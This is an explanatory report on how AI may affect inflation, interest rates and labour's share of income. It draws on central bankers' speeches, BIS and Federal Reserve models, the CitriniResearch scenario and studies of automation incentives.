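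As Fed chair, Warsh stayed optimistic but became less definite about timing. On taking office in May, he said that growth could remain strong while inflation fell, according to Invezz's *Kevin Warsh signals reform push in first speech as Fed Chair* (2026). At his first press conference, on 17 June, he spoke of "a race between supply and demand", according to American Banker's *'We have a task force for that'*. The Fed has a task force to study AI, productivity and jobs. Its leaders are the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, the Stanford economist Charles Jones, who is on leave at Anthropic, and Asha Sharma of Microsoft, according to the Federal Reserve's *Productivity and Jobs* (2026). All three have professional ties to companies that build or finance AI.

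At the ECB's annual forum in Sintra, Portugal, Warsh said that the AI revolution was only in its "first to second inning", according to Reuters' *AI hopes and fears dominate global central bank meet* (2026). He also said that inflation was still too high, even though Fed officials had become more open to the idea that AI would eventually lower it. Most policymakers there thought it risky to cut rates based on productivity gains that had yet to arrive, according to The Next Web's *AI’s hopes and fears take over the world’s big central-bank gathering* (2026). They worried that spending on data centres would raise demand first.

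Many of Warsh's colleagues share that worry. Michael Barr, a Fed governor quoted by Employ America, called the AI boom "unlikely to be a reason for lowering policy rates". Lisa Cook, another governor, thought lower rates would raise inflation in the short term because investment was already adding to demand. When the committee left rates unchanged in July, three members voted for an increase.

In his Jackson Hole speech on 28 August, Warsh turned his earlier forecast into questions, asking whether AI would cause a significant, sustained rise in productivity, and "if so, when?" He said the task forces' recommendations would not affect current decisions. Inflation over the previous 12 months was 3.7%, and he said the Fed should focus mainly on prices.

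On 16 September the Fed raised its main rate by a quarter of a percentage point, to a range of 3.75% to 4%, the first rate change under Warsh (Irwin, 2026, *Fed raises rates a quarter point in first move of Warsh era*). Warsh called productivity growth "strong" in the statement announcing the increase (*Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement*, 2026). In October the committee held rates steady, while Cook and Beth Hammack, president of the Cleveland Fed, pressed for another increase (Gioino, 2026, *For the first time since 1992, a Fed governor and president dissented*).

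In his November speech in San Francisco, Warsh spent more time than before on the dangers of AI, including job losses and a fall in share prices. Rugaber noted that he did not mention inflation, although many of his colleagues blamed data centre construction for faster price increases.

Warsh seems to still believe that AI will lower inflation in the long run, but no longer to conclude that rates should be lower now. Levin (2026) made a similar distinction in *Warsh's AI optimism may box him in at the Fed*, calling the disinflation thesis a long-run bet at a time when AI was adding to inflation. It is hard to tell how much of the change reflects Warsh's own thinking, because the chair has only one of 12 votes and speaks for the whole committee when announcing a decision.

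### Who gains, on this view

Warsh's case assumes that workers and consumers receive a large part of the AI gains. In the clerk's example, her real pay grows three times as fast when inflation falls from 3% to 1%, while the labour share stays the same. According to FedScoop, Warsh told a House committee that there would be "more labor", more wages and more compensation, but only if AI followed earlier trends, and he thought this shock was probably bigger.

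The 1990s are a less clear guide on this point than they first appear. Greenspan told Congress in February 1997 that job insecurity was holding down pay. He cited a survey in which 46% of workers at large firms feared a layoff in 1996, up from 25% in 1991, when the economy was much weaker. Fear helped to keep inflation low, as it would on Panetta's automation path, but it did so by restraining wage demands. Households did not cut their spending, and they saved less of their income as the decade went on and share prices rose. Workers' pay grew faster in the last years of the boom, and Warsh's optimism depends on that happening again.

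His hopeful scenario also combines early disinflation with widely shared gains, which Panetta places on different paths. The two can occur together if AI raises capacity quickly, firms compete on price and households don't spend their gains until they receive them.

By August, three weeks before Panetta's speech, Warsh was treating the division of AI's gains as an open question. At Jackson Hole he asked how much would go at first to the owners of scarce assets, such as AI labs, chipmakers and energy producers, and how much would later reach other businesses and consumers. In November he described three scenarios, presented as illustrations rather than forecasts. In the best one, workers and owners both benefit and the economy stays close to full employment, according to Inquisitr's *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh maps 3 AI scenarios, including job losses* (2026). In another, growth is still above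 average, but automation raises unemployment.

Hetzel warns against cutting rates in that second scenario. Cheaper credit does little for people whose jobs have disappeared for good, and he argues that the Fed fuelled inflation after the pandemic by treating similar unemployment as a lack of demand. He grants that the two cases differ in an important way, because AI would raise the economy's capacity, whereas the pandemic lowered it.

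Another argument for lower rates is that the neutral rate is falling because the labour share is falling during the AI boom. It starts from the opposite assumption about who gains. Analysts published on MacroMicro, an investor research site, describe this reasoning as part of the case for rate cuts but reject it, because they expect the boom to raise the neutral rate. If the argument were right, the Fed would be cutting rates to offset weak spending by workers, and Warsh's promised rise in real pay would not have arrived.

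## The view that AI will raise inflation before it lowers it

Most of Warsh's critics agree with him that AI will raise productive capacity, but disagree about the years before it does. Firms have to build data centres before they can use them, and households and investors may spend the gains they expect from AI before those gains exist. Demand would then grow before capacity, so inflation would rise before it fell.

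Panetta partly shares this view, since he said AI investment was already adding to demand in the leading countries. Three other central bankers discussed the view in the spring of 2026. Isabel Schnabel thought early inflation was likely, Austan Goolsbee thought it depended on what people expect, and Joachim Nagel thought it was possible.

### How far each of them goes

*Navigating inflation and employment in an era of supply shocks and AI* is a speech that Schnabel (2026), a member of the ECB's Executive Board, gave in New York on 6 March. She said that in the short run AI is "more likely to be inflationary than disinflationary". She argued that it needs large investments in energy-intensive data centres and may cause new shortages of specialised chips and skilled labour. She gave no figure and did not say how long the short run would last. In the long run, she thought AI could ease labour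 shortages caused by ageing and lower immigration.

Her answer to people who want rate cuts is that leaving rates unchanged may loosen policy enough, though she did not ask for higher rates because of AI. Faster productivity growth would raise the neutral rate, so a central bank that kept its policy rate the same would be loosening policy, unless inflation fell just as fast and raised the real rate too.

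Schnabel also gave two reasons to be more careful than Greenspan was in the 1990s. One is that people's inflation expectations are more fragile after the recent surge, so a mistake would do more harm. The other is that productivity data were already improving by the mid-1990s, while euro-area productivity growth is still weak. The second reason is doubtful because, as she acknowledged earlier in the speech, Greenspan made his case before the improvement was visible in the headline figures.

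Goolsbee, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, made his argument in Los Angeles on 6 May and presented it with a model at Stanford's Hoover Institution two days later. He said expected gains could "overheat the economy before the productivity boom has actually arrived" (quoted in Kitco, 2026). In Goolsbee (2026), *Remarks at the Hoover Institution Monetary Policy Conference 2026*, he recalled his earlier argument that US productivity growth had picked up, probably because of technology, including AI.

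He asked whether 2026 was more like 1995, when few people had noticed the productivity boom, or 1999, when everyone was celebrating it. The Fed has room to lower rates in a year like 1995, but may have to raise them in a year like 1999 because of what he called "counting-the-chickens" behaviour. Axios' *Why an AI productivity boom could justify higher rates* (2026) adds that business leaders take the AI boom for granted more widely than they ever did the 1990s boom.

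In Tokyo on 28 May, Goolsbee said that an oil or supply-chain shock makes the problem worse, and that the pressure on rates could spread to other countries along with the technology. Ann Saphir of Reuters noted that he did not explain how a supply shock would worsen the problem. One plausible reason is that it lowers capacity just as hopeful households are raising demand.

Nagel (2026), president of Germany's Bundesbank, was the most cautious, calling AI's effects on inflation "still uncertain" in a speech in Rome on 21 April. He first described AI lowering firms' costs and dampening inflation before higher incomes, investment and electricity use push it up, the reverse of Schnabel's sequence. He then allowed that AI "may become initially inflationary" if demand rises in anticipation. He also mentioned a risk that has little to do with demand: pricing algorithms can learn to charge more than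 competitive prices without communicating with one another.

### Spending income before it arrives

Suppose a household earns €50,000 a year and learns that AI will raise its income by an extra 1% a year for ten years, and that the gain will then last. Over 30 years this adds about €133,000. If the household ignores interest and spreads the money evenly, it spends about €4,400 more each year, starting now. But its income rises by only €500 in the first year, so it has to borrow the other €3,900 or take it from savings.

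One household can do this, but all households cannot do it at once, because in the first year the economy produces only 1% more. Either prices rise or the central bank raises interest rates until enough people prefer to wait. In the simplest models, economists write the rate that makes them wait as:

*neutral rate = impatience + σ × expected growth of consumption*

Impatience is the real interest rate at which people who expect no growth are content to keep their spending constant. σ (sigma) measures how strongly people dislike having less now than later. If σ is 1, an extra percentage point of expected growth raises the neutral rate by one percentage point.

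The Harvard economist Kenneth Rogoff reasoned in much the same way at the Hoover conference. According to the Hoover Institution (2026), he doubted that AI is disinflationary, because the Fed determines inflation in the long run. He thought the more important question was how AI affects the real interest rate. He said the rate should rise to stop people from spending future wealth now and to attract the savings that AI investment needs.

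### Building data centres

A data centre uses builders, chips and electricity long before it helps anyone produce more. This demand can raise prices even if the economy as a whole has idle capacity, because unemployed people may not have the skills the work requires. Axios gives the example of a project that drives up the price of heating and air-conditioning contractors, so other builders have to pay more for them too.

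Nagel said AI investment contributed about 1 percentage point to US growth in 2025, more than information technology did during the dot-com boom. This figure somewhat overstates the pressure on American capacity, since much of the equipment comes from Asia.

Building also takes time. Nagel said that a new data centre in Dublin or Frankfurt can wait three to five years for power. He also cited reports that about half of the projects planned in the United States have been delayed or cancelled. Delays postpone both the extra capacity and some of the spending, while cancelled projects add to neither.

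A finished data centre raises productive capacity only when firms find good uses for it. Nagel recalled that factories bought electric motors long before they reorganised production around them, so the gains from electricity took decades. He expects AI to spread much faster, but demand could still exceed capacity for some time after the data centres are built.

Energy adds to the inflationary pressure. Lane cited simulations by economists at the International Monetary Fund in which AI raises US electricity prices by 8.6% by 2030. Such projections don't show how energy and equipment prices have changed so far.

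The effect may be smaller in Europe. Lane said that if AI activity stays concentrated in the United States and China, European investment and energy demand will rise fairly little, and Europe would import some inflation through more expensive commodities and components. If AI spreads widely in Europe and needs local equipment, domestic inflation pressure will be stronger. Nagel reported that firms in Germany already spend about as much on generative AI as on traditional digital investment, but most of the AI spending goes on running costs such as permanent IT staff and subscriptions, which require far less construction work than data centres.

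### Rising share prices

Expected profits raise share prices today, and shareholders who feel richer may spend more. Axios gives the hypothetical example of an investor who buys a boat after her Nvidia shares rise. She doesn't need an opinion about future productivity, because other investors' optimism has already raised the share price.

The invented economy from earlier sections produces €1,000 billion a year. If its shares gain €100 billion in value and their owners spend 3 cents of each extra euro, demand rises by €3 billion, or 0.3% of capacity, and inflation rises by 0.06 percentage points. The effect is small, but it would grow with the size of the share boom and with the fraction of the gain that owners spend, which economists have tried to measure.

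Shareholders may spend early even on Panetta's automation path, where workers cut their spending. But the shareholders' spending could fall quickly if share prices dropped before AI had added much capacity.

### The BIS model of anticipated and unanticipated gains

*The impact of artificial intelligence on output and inflation* (2024) contains the most detailed model of how expectations affect the path of inflation. Iñaki Aldasoro, Sebastian Doerr, Leonardo Gambacorta and Daniel Rees of the BIS, a bank that central banks own, modelled the US economy as a set of industries that buy from one another in proportions based on official statistics. In the model, households work, consume, save and invest. Firms have some power over their prices, and the central bank follows a version of the Taylor rule, a formula for raising the interest rate when inflation or output is too high.

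Aldasoro and colleagues model AI as ten years of faster productivity growth. To divide the gains among industries, they used an index of exposure to AI. It is based on a survey in which respondents judged which of ten AI applications could help with which of 52 abilities that people use at work. An occupation's exposure depends on the abilities it requires, and an industry's exposure depends on its workers' occupations. Finance and insurance are among the most exposed industries, and farming and transport are among the least.

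The BIS economists then compared two cases. When people do not anticipate the gains, supply grows first, inflation falls and the central bank lowers its rate. As incomes and investment catch up, demand pushes inflation up moderately, and the interest rate ends up above its starting level. When people do anticipate the gains, inflation rises immediately. Households consume more right away, investment takes longer to pick up, and output grows more slowly at first. In the model, inflation ends up at the same level in both cases.

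Nagel cites this paper, and the two sequences in his speech match its two cases. Only the anticipated case supports the view that inflation comes first.

Output growth and the path of inflation also depend on which industries AI improves. For the same rise in total productivity, output grows twice as much if AI improves industries that make consumption goods as it does if AI improves those that make investment goods. It makes little difference whether AI augments labour or capital.

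Panetta thinks the division between workers and owners matters a great deal. That last result is evidence against his view only if the model's workers and owners differ in how much they spend, as real ones may.

In *Artificial intelligence, labour markets and inflation*, a policy brief from July 2024, Aldasoro, Doerr, the same two colleagues and Gaston Gelos judged early disinflation more likely, based on evidence from past technologies. They added that AI would be more disinflationary if displaced workers lacked the skills for the new tasks, because those workers would take longer to find work and spend less in the meantime.

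By 2026, conditions had changed. In the BIS bulletin *AI and the global economy*, Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues described a large investment boom, increasingly financed by debt, along with rising share prices and wealth effects that differ across countries. The productivity gains were still uncertain. They also warned that AI makes the signals central banks rely on harder to read, because it changes demand and supply at the same time.

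This boom fits neither of the 2024 cases neatly. People clearly anticipate gains, as in the inflationary case, but investment starts slowly in that case, whereas in 2026 it has driven the boom. The model may therefore underestimate early inflation from data centres, even if it assumes households look further ahead than they do.

The size of the gains is uncertain too. In 2024 the BIS economists cited estimates that AI would raise annual growth in output per worker by 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points over the next decade. The BIS has since put the median estimate at about 0.5 points a year, but that figure is for total factor productivity, which measures how efficiently an economy uses labour and capital together. Smaller gains would reduce inflation less later, and if people expect small gains, they would overspend less now.

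### What the central bank does about it

*The AI Revolution and Monetary Policy* (2026), an account of the model from Goolsbee's bank, the Chicago Fed, shows that his argument is mainly about interest rates rather than inflation. The model has households, firms and a central bank, but no machines or buildings, so it leaves out data centres and isolates the effect of early consumption. In the model, productivity grows 1 percentage point faster than usual for ten years. The central bank follows a Taylor rule that starts from the neutral rate, and in two of the three cases below it adjusts the rule when the neutral rate changes.

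| | Gains are a surprise | Gains are expected, bank acts at once | Gains are expected, bank waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | Below target | Below target | Above target for about five years, then below |
| Interest rate | About 0.75 points lower | About 0.5 points higher | Rises by more than 0.5 points |

Inflation falls by about the same amount in the first two cases, even though output is above capacity, because wages lag behind productivity. Only the interest rate differs, by 1.25 points, so the neutral rate rises by roughly that much when people expect the gains.

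In this model, AI raises inflation first only if the central bank fails to respond to the higher neutral rate. If it waits for inflation to appear, the economy overheats and rates eventually have to rise further than they otherwise would have. When Goolsbee said "the bigger the hype, the more rates would need to rise", he was describing the rate increases needed to prevent inflation.

A real central bank, however, can't be sure that the hype is justified, whereas the one in the model knows the size and length of the boom from the first day. Later in the Hoover discussion, Goolsbee conceded that uncertainty about AI's effect on productivity might be a reason to wait.

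The St. Louis Fed's *Can AI Optimism Raise Inflation?* (2026) examines what happens if the optimists are wrong. Its model includes investment and a central bank that raises rates in response to inflation. In the model, households and firms learn that productivity will be substantially higher in a year. They spend more immediately, so inflation rises although capacity has not changed.

If the gains arrive on time, inflation falls back towards 2% and the Fed can cut rates. If the Fed keeps its rate constant throughout, inflation jumps further and stays above target even after the gains arrive, because the neutral rate has gone up. If the gains never come, growth drops sharply but inflation stays high for a long time, because the extra demand has built up without the capacity to meet it.

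The last outcome is the strongest argument against cutting rates because productivity is expected to rise. A central bank that did so would have added to a boom based on mistaken expectations, and would then have to fight inflation in a weak economy.

### Lane's reply

These anticipation results all require people to act on income they expect but have not yet received. Lane doubts that people will do this much, because they change their habits slowly, learn about AI's effects only as those effects happen, and do not know how they will fare.

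Christopher Waller, a Fed governor on the same Hoover panel as Goolsbee, also raised the point about habits. The Chicago Fed economists then added habits of realistic strength to their model, and the main results did not change much. Waller also suggested including people who live payday to payday and cannot borrow against future income. With about a third of households in that position, rates still had to rise when people expected the gains. They had to rise even when the share was 99%, because the neutral rate depends on the households that can save.

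These checks support Goolsbee on the direction of interest rates. They bear less on Waller's broader objection that wealth effects are fairly small in practice, because testing that requires evidence about real households.

Slow learning is a more serious problem. The household would spend €4,400 more a year if it foresaw ten years of gains. If it believes only in the pay rise it has already received, it spends €500 more, the same amount it has added to output. It then behaves like the households in the Chicago Fed's surprise case, where productivity keeps growing faster than they expect and the interest rate falls.

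Real households probably expect some of the gains but not all of them. If the effects of expected and unexpected gains simply add up, the Chicago figures imply that the half-point rise and the three-quarter-point cut cancel out when people expect 60% of the gains. By this rough calculation from a simple model, the central bank would need higher rates, as Goolsbee concludes, only if people expected more than that.

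A worker can expect an AI boom and still save more because she doubts she will share in the gains. Schnabel noted in her speech that such saving, like greater inequality, could counteract the rise in the neutral rate. Consumption will therefore rise early only if many people expect a share of the gains, which is why Panetta links prolonged inflation to the new-task path.

Lane's reply weakens the argument about data centres much less. Building and running them creates demand for contractors and electricity whatever households believe, and Lane himself counts investment and energy demand as inflationary. The view that inflation comes first is therefore strongest for countries that are building a lot of AI infrastructure, and weaker where it relies on households spending more now because they expect a boom.

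Demand that is too strong during the investment phase could later become too weak. Lane described a scenario, based on work by the economist Ricardo Caballero, in which optimism about AI feeds an investment surge. Interest rates start high but later fall sharply, because capital has become abundant and most of the income goes to owners who save a lot of it. A loss of confidence could also cause a crash, and with it weak demand, before the economy reaches that point.

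## The view that automation could leave too little spending

Workers are also customers, so if AI lets firms replace many of them quickly and nobody else spends the income they lose, firms could have the capacity to produce far more than they can sell. This is a stronger form of Panetta's automation path. He said worried households could bring disinflation sooner, whereas the pessimists fear a slump in which each round of layoffs causes the next.

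### The Citrini scenario

The best-known version is a piece of fiction, CitriniResearch's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026). It is written as a memo from June 2028, when US unemployment has reached 10.2% and the S&P 500 has fallen 38% from its peak. The investment research firm published it on 22 February with a co-author, Alap Shah, and called it "a scenario, not a prediction". Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that it may have contributed to a fall in share prices that week.

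The story starts when AI coding tools become so good that large companies can threaten to write their own software, and their suppliers have to offer discounts. The suppliers lay off staff, spend the savings on AI and then need even fewer people. Other firms with large office payrolls do the same. AI shopping assistants also compare every price, which ruins businesses that relied on customers' habits or impatience, such as delivery apps.

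In CitriniResearch's scenario, profits and output per hour soar at first. The firm calls the new output "Ghost GDP" because the income goes to owners of computing power and never reaches most consumers. A product manager who earned $180,000 loses her job and then drives for Uber for $45,000. People like her push down pay for other drivers, and those who still have good jobs save more in case they lose theirs. Well-paid workers do so much of the spending that a 2% fall in white-collar employment cuts discretionary consumer spending by 3% to 4%.

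In this scenario, the United States is in recession by the second quarter of 2027. Software companies then default on loans that life insurers helped to finance, and share prices crash in November. By mid-2028, investors are asking whether even borrowers with excellent credit can repay their mortgages. Federal tax receipts, which depend mainly on people's pay, are 12% below forecast just as more people need help.

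The scenario has "no natural brake" because weak sales give firms another reason to replace workers. In one example, a company cuts its annual spending on employees from $100 million to $70 million and raises its spending on AI from $5 million to $20 million, which lowers its total costs by $15 million.

In the same example, employees lose $30 million. Half of that goes to AI suppliers, who have to pay for chips, electricity and staff. The other $15 million becomes profit, or a saving for customers if the firm lowers its prices. Total spending falls only if the recipients spend less of the money than the employees did, and the scenario leaves open whether they would. It also has the big technology companies spending $150 billion to $200 billion a quarter on data centres, a large source of demand that counts against its claim that the economy would have too little.

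Some critics doubted that automation would spread so quickly. Frank Flight of the trading firm Citadel Securities pointed out that job advertisements for software engineers had risen by 11% in a year, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*. Flight also argued that replacing office workers on this scale would take far more computing power, and that if demand pushed the price of computing above the cost of human labour, firms would keep their staff. The job figures describe early 2026 and cannot rule out faster adoption by 2028. The argument about computing costs seems more convincing for the next few years than for the long run, since firms keep building data centres.

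The economist Brian Albrecht objected in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* that the scenario stops when workers lose income and leaves out what happens to the price of the services they used to provide. This is a little unfair, because the scenario includes many falling prices, from software to estate agents' commissions. But it treats them almost entirely as lost revenue for sellers rather than savings for buyers.

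### Why firms might automate anyway

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) presents a model in which sensible managers go ahead with layoffs even though they fully foresee that their firms will lose customers as a result.

In the model, identical firms in one industry each decide what share of their tasks to give to AI. One example, using values from the paper scaled to euros, has seven firms. A task costs €100 if a worker does it and €30 if AI does, so automating it saves €70, but each further task is harder to automate than the last. Displaced workers recover 30% of their lost pay through new jobs or benefits. Workers spend half of their income on the industry's products, and owners buy none of them.

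Each automated task therefore takes €70 from workers and reduces the industry's sales by €35. The seven firms share the lost sales equally, so the firm that automates the task loses €5 and its rivals lose €30 between them. That firm weighs its €70 saving against its own €5 loss, while the firms as a group should weigh the saving against the full €35.

| | No automation | Best for the firms together | What each firm chooses |
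|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks automated | 0% | 35% | 65% |
| Change in profit per 100 tasks | none | +€613 | +€163 |
| Workers' income per 100 tasks | €10,000 | €7,550 | €5,450 |

Both workers and owners would be better off at 35%. But 65% is the most profitable choice for each firm whatever its rivals do, so a firm that holds back only helps its rivals. A monopolist would stop at 35% because it would bear the whole loss of sales, and more competition makes the problem worse.

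Firms can even end up poorer than if AI had never arrived. Suppose AI is easy to install but costs €70 per task, so it saves only €30. Each firm still sees a gain of €25 per task, so it automates everything, but together the firms lose €35 of sales for every €30 they save. This happens only if AI is mediocre, because if it were free as well as easy to install, the firms would save €100 per task, more than the displaced worker could have spent.

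Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas tested six remedies. The table applies them to the seven firms, using illustrative sizes for retraining, the agreement and profit sharing.

| Remedy | Firms automate | Best for the firms together |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining that doubles recovered pay to 60% | 67% | 50% |
| Basic income for everyone | 65% | 35% |
| Tax on profits | 65% | 35% |
| Workers receive all profits | 61% | 35% |
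| Agreement among four of the seven firms | 50% (members), 65% (others) | 35% |
| Tax of €30 per automated task | 35% | 35% |

Only the automation tax closes the gap, because it charges each firm for the €30 its rivals lose. A profit tax takes the same fraction of every euro of profit, so the most profitable choice stays the same. A basic income raises a firm's sales by the same amount however much the firm automates. Retraining would close the gap only if displaced workers recovered all their lost pay. If they moved to better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little.

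A basic income fails to slow automation, but it still gives customers money to spend, so its effect on automation is an incomplete test for a central bank. In the model, prices fall until customers buy everything the firms make, so no goods go unsold. There is also no interest rate, and nobody borrows the owners' savings to invest. The model gives a good reason to expect too much automation in competitive industries, but it cannot show that a whole economy will lack demand. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe a vulnerability rather than a crisis already under way, though they think layoffs that spread across industries would make it worse.

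### Caballero's two outcomes

Owners' savings are central to a model by the MIT economist Ricardo Caballero. In the February version, which Lane drew on, the economy can settle into either a state with little capital, hardly any AI and a higher interest rate, or one with plenty of capital, widespread AI and a lower rate.

*Speculative-Growth and the AI “Bubble”* (Caballero, 2026) gives two reasons why AI makes the second state possible. AI works like extra labour, so investment stays profitable for longer than usual as capital accumulates. It also shifts income to owners of capital, who save a larger share as they get richer and accept a lower return on their wealth.

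The economy moves from the first state to the second only if investors become optimistic together. Share prices then jump and firms invest heavily, which keeps interest rates high. Rates fall sharply only later, when owners have become much richer and are saving more. The high share prices are justified as long as people keep believing in them. If confidence fails halfway, prices drop, investment collapses and the economy slides back to the first state, which makes the pessimism self-fulfilling.

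In a revision dated 11 June, Caballero (2026) changed how the boom starts. In the new version, rational investors would never start it, so the economy needs a spell of excessive optimism, and share prices must eventually fall. If they fall after firms have installed enough capital, the economy keeps the capital and moves to the second state, but if they fall before then, the boom collapses.

The values behind his charts are only illustrative, but they imply that the second state has about 30% more capital than the first. Workers receive about 62% of income instead of 67%, yet their wages are about 3% higher. The real interest rate is about 2.6%, compared with 3% at the start.

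Neither state has too little spending. In this model, the interest rate always falls far enough for someone to use the owners' savings, and wages never drop below their starting level. The model supports the pessimists only if real interest rates cannot fall as freely, or if the boom ends in a crash.

Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a US think tank, estimated how much a crash in share prices could reduce spending. US households own about $40 trillion of shares, so they would lose about $10 trillion if prices fell by a quarter relative to profits. If they cut their spending by 3 cents for each dollar lost, demand would fall by $300 billion a year, or about 1% of US output.

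### Owners' saving and lower prices

The oldest reply to the pessimists is Say's law, the idea that producing something creates enough income to buy it. Gerard MacDonell, quoted by Finviz, argued that income from AI has to go to someone, who will probably spend or invest it. Flight similarly argued that the Citrini scenario could happen only if labour income collapsed and owners left their profits idle.

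That condition is stricter than it needs to be, since demand can fall short if owners leave only part of their income idle. Saving also becomes investment only when firms want to build, and they build when they expect customers. Connolly (2026), writing in the magazine The International Economy, denies that Say's law holds in an economy with money. He recalls that in the summer of 2000, company leaders suddenly realised there would be no demand for all the capacity they were creating. During an investment boom, owners' saving is therefore a good answer to the worry about too little spending, but it is a weaker one once the boom ends.

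Lower prices could also support spending. The economist Paul Krugman accepts in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market* that people who lose from AI will spend less. But large productivity gains would lower prices, which would raise everyone else's real income and let them spend more. He could not think of a case in which disruption by a new technology had caused an economic crisis of this kind.

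Lower prices help people in debt much less. Suppose a worker's pay falls from €4,000 to €3,000 a month, prices fall by 10% and her mortgage payment stays at €1,500. Her pay buys about 17% less, but after the mortgage she has €1,500 left instead of €2,500, and that buys a third less. If many households are in her position, they may cut their spending by more than those who gain from automation raise theirs. Some will also default, and banks that lose money may lend less to everyone.

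### Rate cuts and the lower limit

The economics writer Noah Smith (2026) thought AI probably wouldn't crash the economy, and wrote that if it did, "we know how to deal with it". Central banks usually respond to a slump by cutting interest rates until households and firms spend more. MacDonell said the Fed had room to cut, and with its main rate at 3.75% to 4% after the October meeting, it could still cut by almost 4 percentage points. A severe recession could use all of that. The Fed cut rates by 4.75 points in 2001 and by about 5 points in 2007 and 2008.

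Central banks cannot cut rates without limit because cash pays 0%. If banks charged savers too much for holding deposits, savers would withdraw their money and keep the cash. The limit is slightly below zero, since storing large amounts of cash is expensive and risky. The ECB's deposit rate was −0.5% between 2019 and 2022.

Spending depends on the real rate, so the lowest possible real rate is:

*lowest real rate = lower limit − expected inflation*

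If the central bank can't cut its policy rate below −0.5% and expected inflation is 2%, the real rate can fall no lower than −2.5%. In an extreme case, automation could shift so much income to savers that the neutral real rate drops to −3%. Even with the policy rate at its limit, the real rate would then be half a point above neutral and would restrain spending. If weak demand also lowered expected inflation to 1%, the lowest possible real rate would rise to −1.5%, which would widen the gap to 1.5 points and make the spending shortfall worse.

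Tyler Cowen doubts that an economy with very capable AI would have too little spending. In Marginal Revolution's *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (2026), he argues that a liquidity trap, in which people hoard extra money instead of spending it, requires bleak conditions for both investment and consumption. An AI boom would offer plenty to invest in. This argument is convincing while the boom lasts, but less so after a crash or once capital is so abundant that few new projects are worth building.

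Central banks can also buy bonds to lower long-term rates. CitriniResearch accepts that bond purchases and rate cuts could calm financial markets, but argues that they would not stop AI from doing a product manager's job for $200 a month. That is true, though monetary policy could still create demand for other work. Cheaper credit might also help firms pay for more automation, so the extra demand could take a long time to reach the people who lost their jobs.

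### Taxes and transfers

Governments can give money to people who will spend it. In the invented economy, where workers spend 80 cents of an extra euro and owners 20 cents, moving €20 billion from owners to workers would raise consumption by €12 billion. The transfer would take four fifths of the €25 billion that owners gain on the automation path. If the government instead borrowed money that owners were going to save anyway, €15 billion of transfers would raise consumption by the same amount. Such borrowing is cheapest when interest rates are very low, which is when the central bank most needs help.

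The difficulty is partly political. In the Citrini scenario, Congress is still arguing about transfers and a tax on AI computing a year after the recession began. Governments that tax mainly wages would also lose revenue until they found ways to tax profits or computing. If displaced workers never recovered their old incomes, the transfers would have to continue for decades, so borrowing alone could not pay for them. In the euro area, national governments make these decisions, and some already have large debts.

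### A temporary or a lasting shortfall

A temporary shortfall is easier to imagine. Liberty Street Economics (2026), a blog of the New York Fed, reported in May that demand from AI had been pushing prices up for two years, so any shortfall was still to come. It could come when firms stop building data centres, before displaced workers have found other jobs. Krugman notes that the 1990s technology boom caused a recession only when it ended. Lane adds that AI could make the next recession worse, whatever causes it, because firms under pressure could use AI to replace the people they lay off. Rate cuts and temporary benefits suit this kind of shortfall well, provided rates start high enough.

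A lasting fall in the labour share is not enough to cause a lasting shortfall in spending. In Britain in the late 18th and early 19th centuries, output per person grew while wages stagnated, a period economists call the Engels' pause. Workers gained little, but people still bought the growing output. Demand would stay too low for many years only if owners kept saving much of their income, firms found little use for those savings, and neither interest rates nor governments could make up the difference.

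The BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* (2026) simulates such a case, the "demand bottleneck", as one of four scenarios that run to 2060. Unlike the Bank of Italy's simulations, its model has two types of household that spend different shares of extra income. In this scenario, firms stop expanding because they see too few customers to justify more capacity, and productivity stalls even though the technology could raise it further.

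Capacity and demand then both stop growing, so the output gap need not keep widening and inflation need not keep falling. A central bank that watched only those two figures might see little wrong, even if the economy was producing far less than AI made possible.

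## Whether the gains go to workers, owners or other countries

Warsh's case depends on workers sharing in the gains from AI, while the fear of too little spending depends on owners keeping most of them. US income statistics for 2026 fit the second outcome better. Studies of jobs and pay support that outcome only for people at the start of their careers, and researchers have found little effect on employment in the euro area so far. Europe also buys much of its AI from American companies, so some of the gains may never reach Europeans.

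### Labour shares in 2026

US employees received 49.6% of gross domestic income as wages and benefits in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). Gross domestic income is all the income earned from production in the country, including profits, rent and interest. It totals about $33 trillion a year, so each percentage point is about $330 billion. Employees are on track to receive less than half of this income in 2026, which would be the first such year since records began in 1929.

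The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* gives a second official measure, which is higher because it covers different kinds of income.

| | Share of gross domestic income | Bureau of Labor Statistics' labour share |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as labour income | Employees' wages and benefits | The same, plus an estimate of what self-employed people earn by working |
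| Compared with | Income of the whole economy, including government and housing | Output of businesses outside farming |
| Figure for 2026 | 49.6% (third quarter) | 52.8% (second quarter) |

The bureau's measure was 53.6% a quarter earlier and has averaged about 55.6% this decade, according to the Saudi newspaper الاقتصادية's *حصة العاملين الأمريكيين من الدخل تهبط إلى أدنى مستوى منذ 1947* (2026). It held roughly steady between 60% and 65% from the Second World War until early this century, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026).

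American workers' pay has grown, but other incomes have grown faster. Neither measure means that workers earn less than they used to. Domestic corporate profits before tax were up 23.4% in the third-quarter figures.

In 2024 employees' pay was a little under half of GDP in the euro area and about 40% in Italy, but much of the difference comes from self-employment. About one Italian worker in five is self-employed, and a self-employed plumber's income does not count as employee pay even though most of it is a reward for her work. The euro-area share had risen over the previous two years as pay caught up with the price rises of 2021 and 2022, so Europe was not then seeing a decline like the American one.

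### Why AI may not explain the fall

The American labour share began to fall about twenty years before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Economists have blamed weaker unions, imports from countries with lower wages and the growth of a few very profitable companies, among other things. Those forces continued after AI arrived, so some of the recent fall would probably have happened without it.

Quarterly figures are also noisy. The bureau's figure dropped by 0.8 points in three months, which is too fast for new software to have changed how a whole economy works. Profits swing more than wages, and statisticians later revise both. In 2026 the oil shock probably raised American energy producers' profits by much more than their payrolls.

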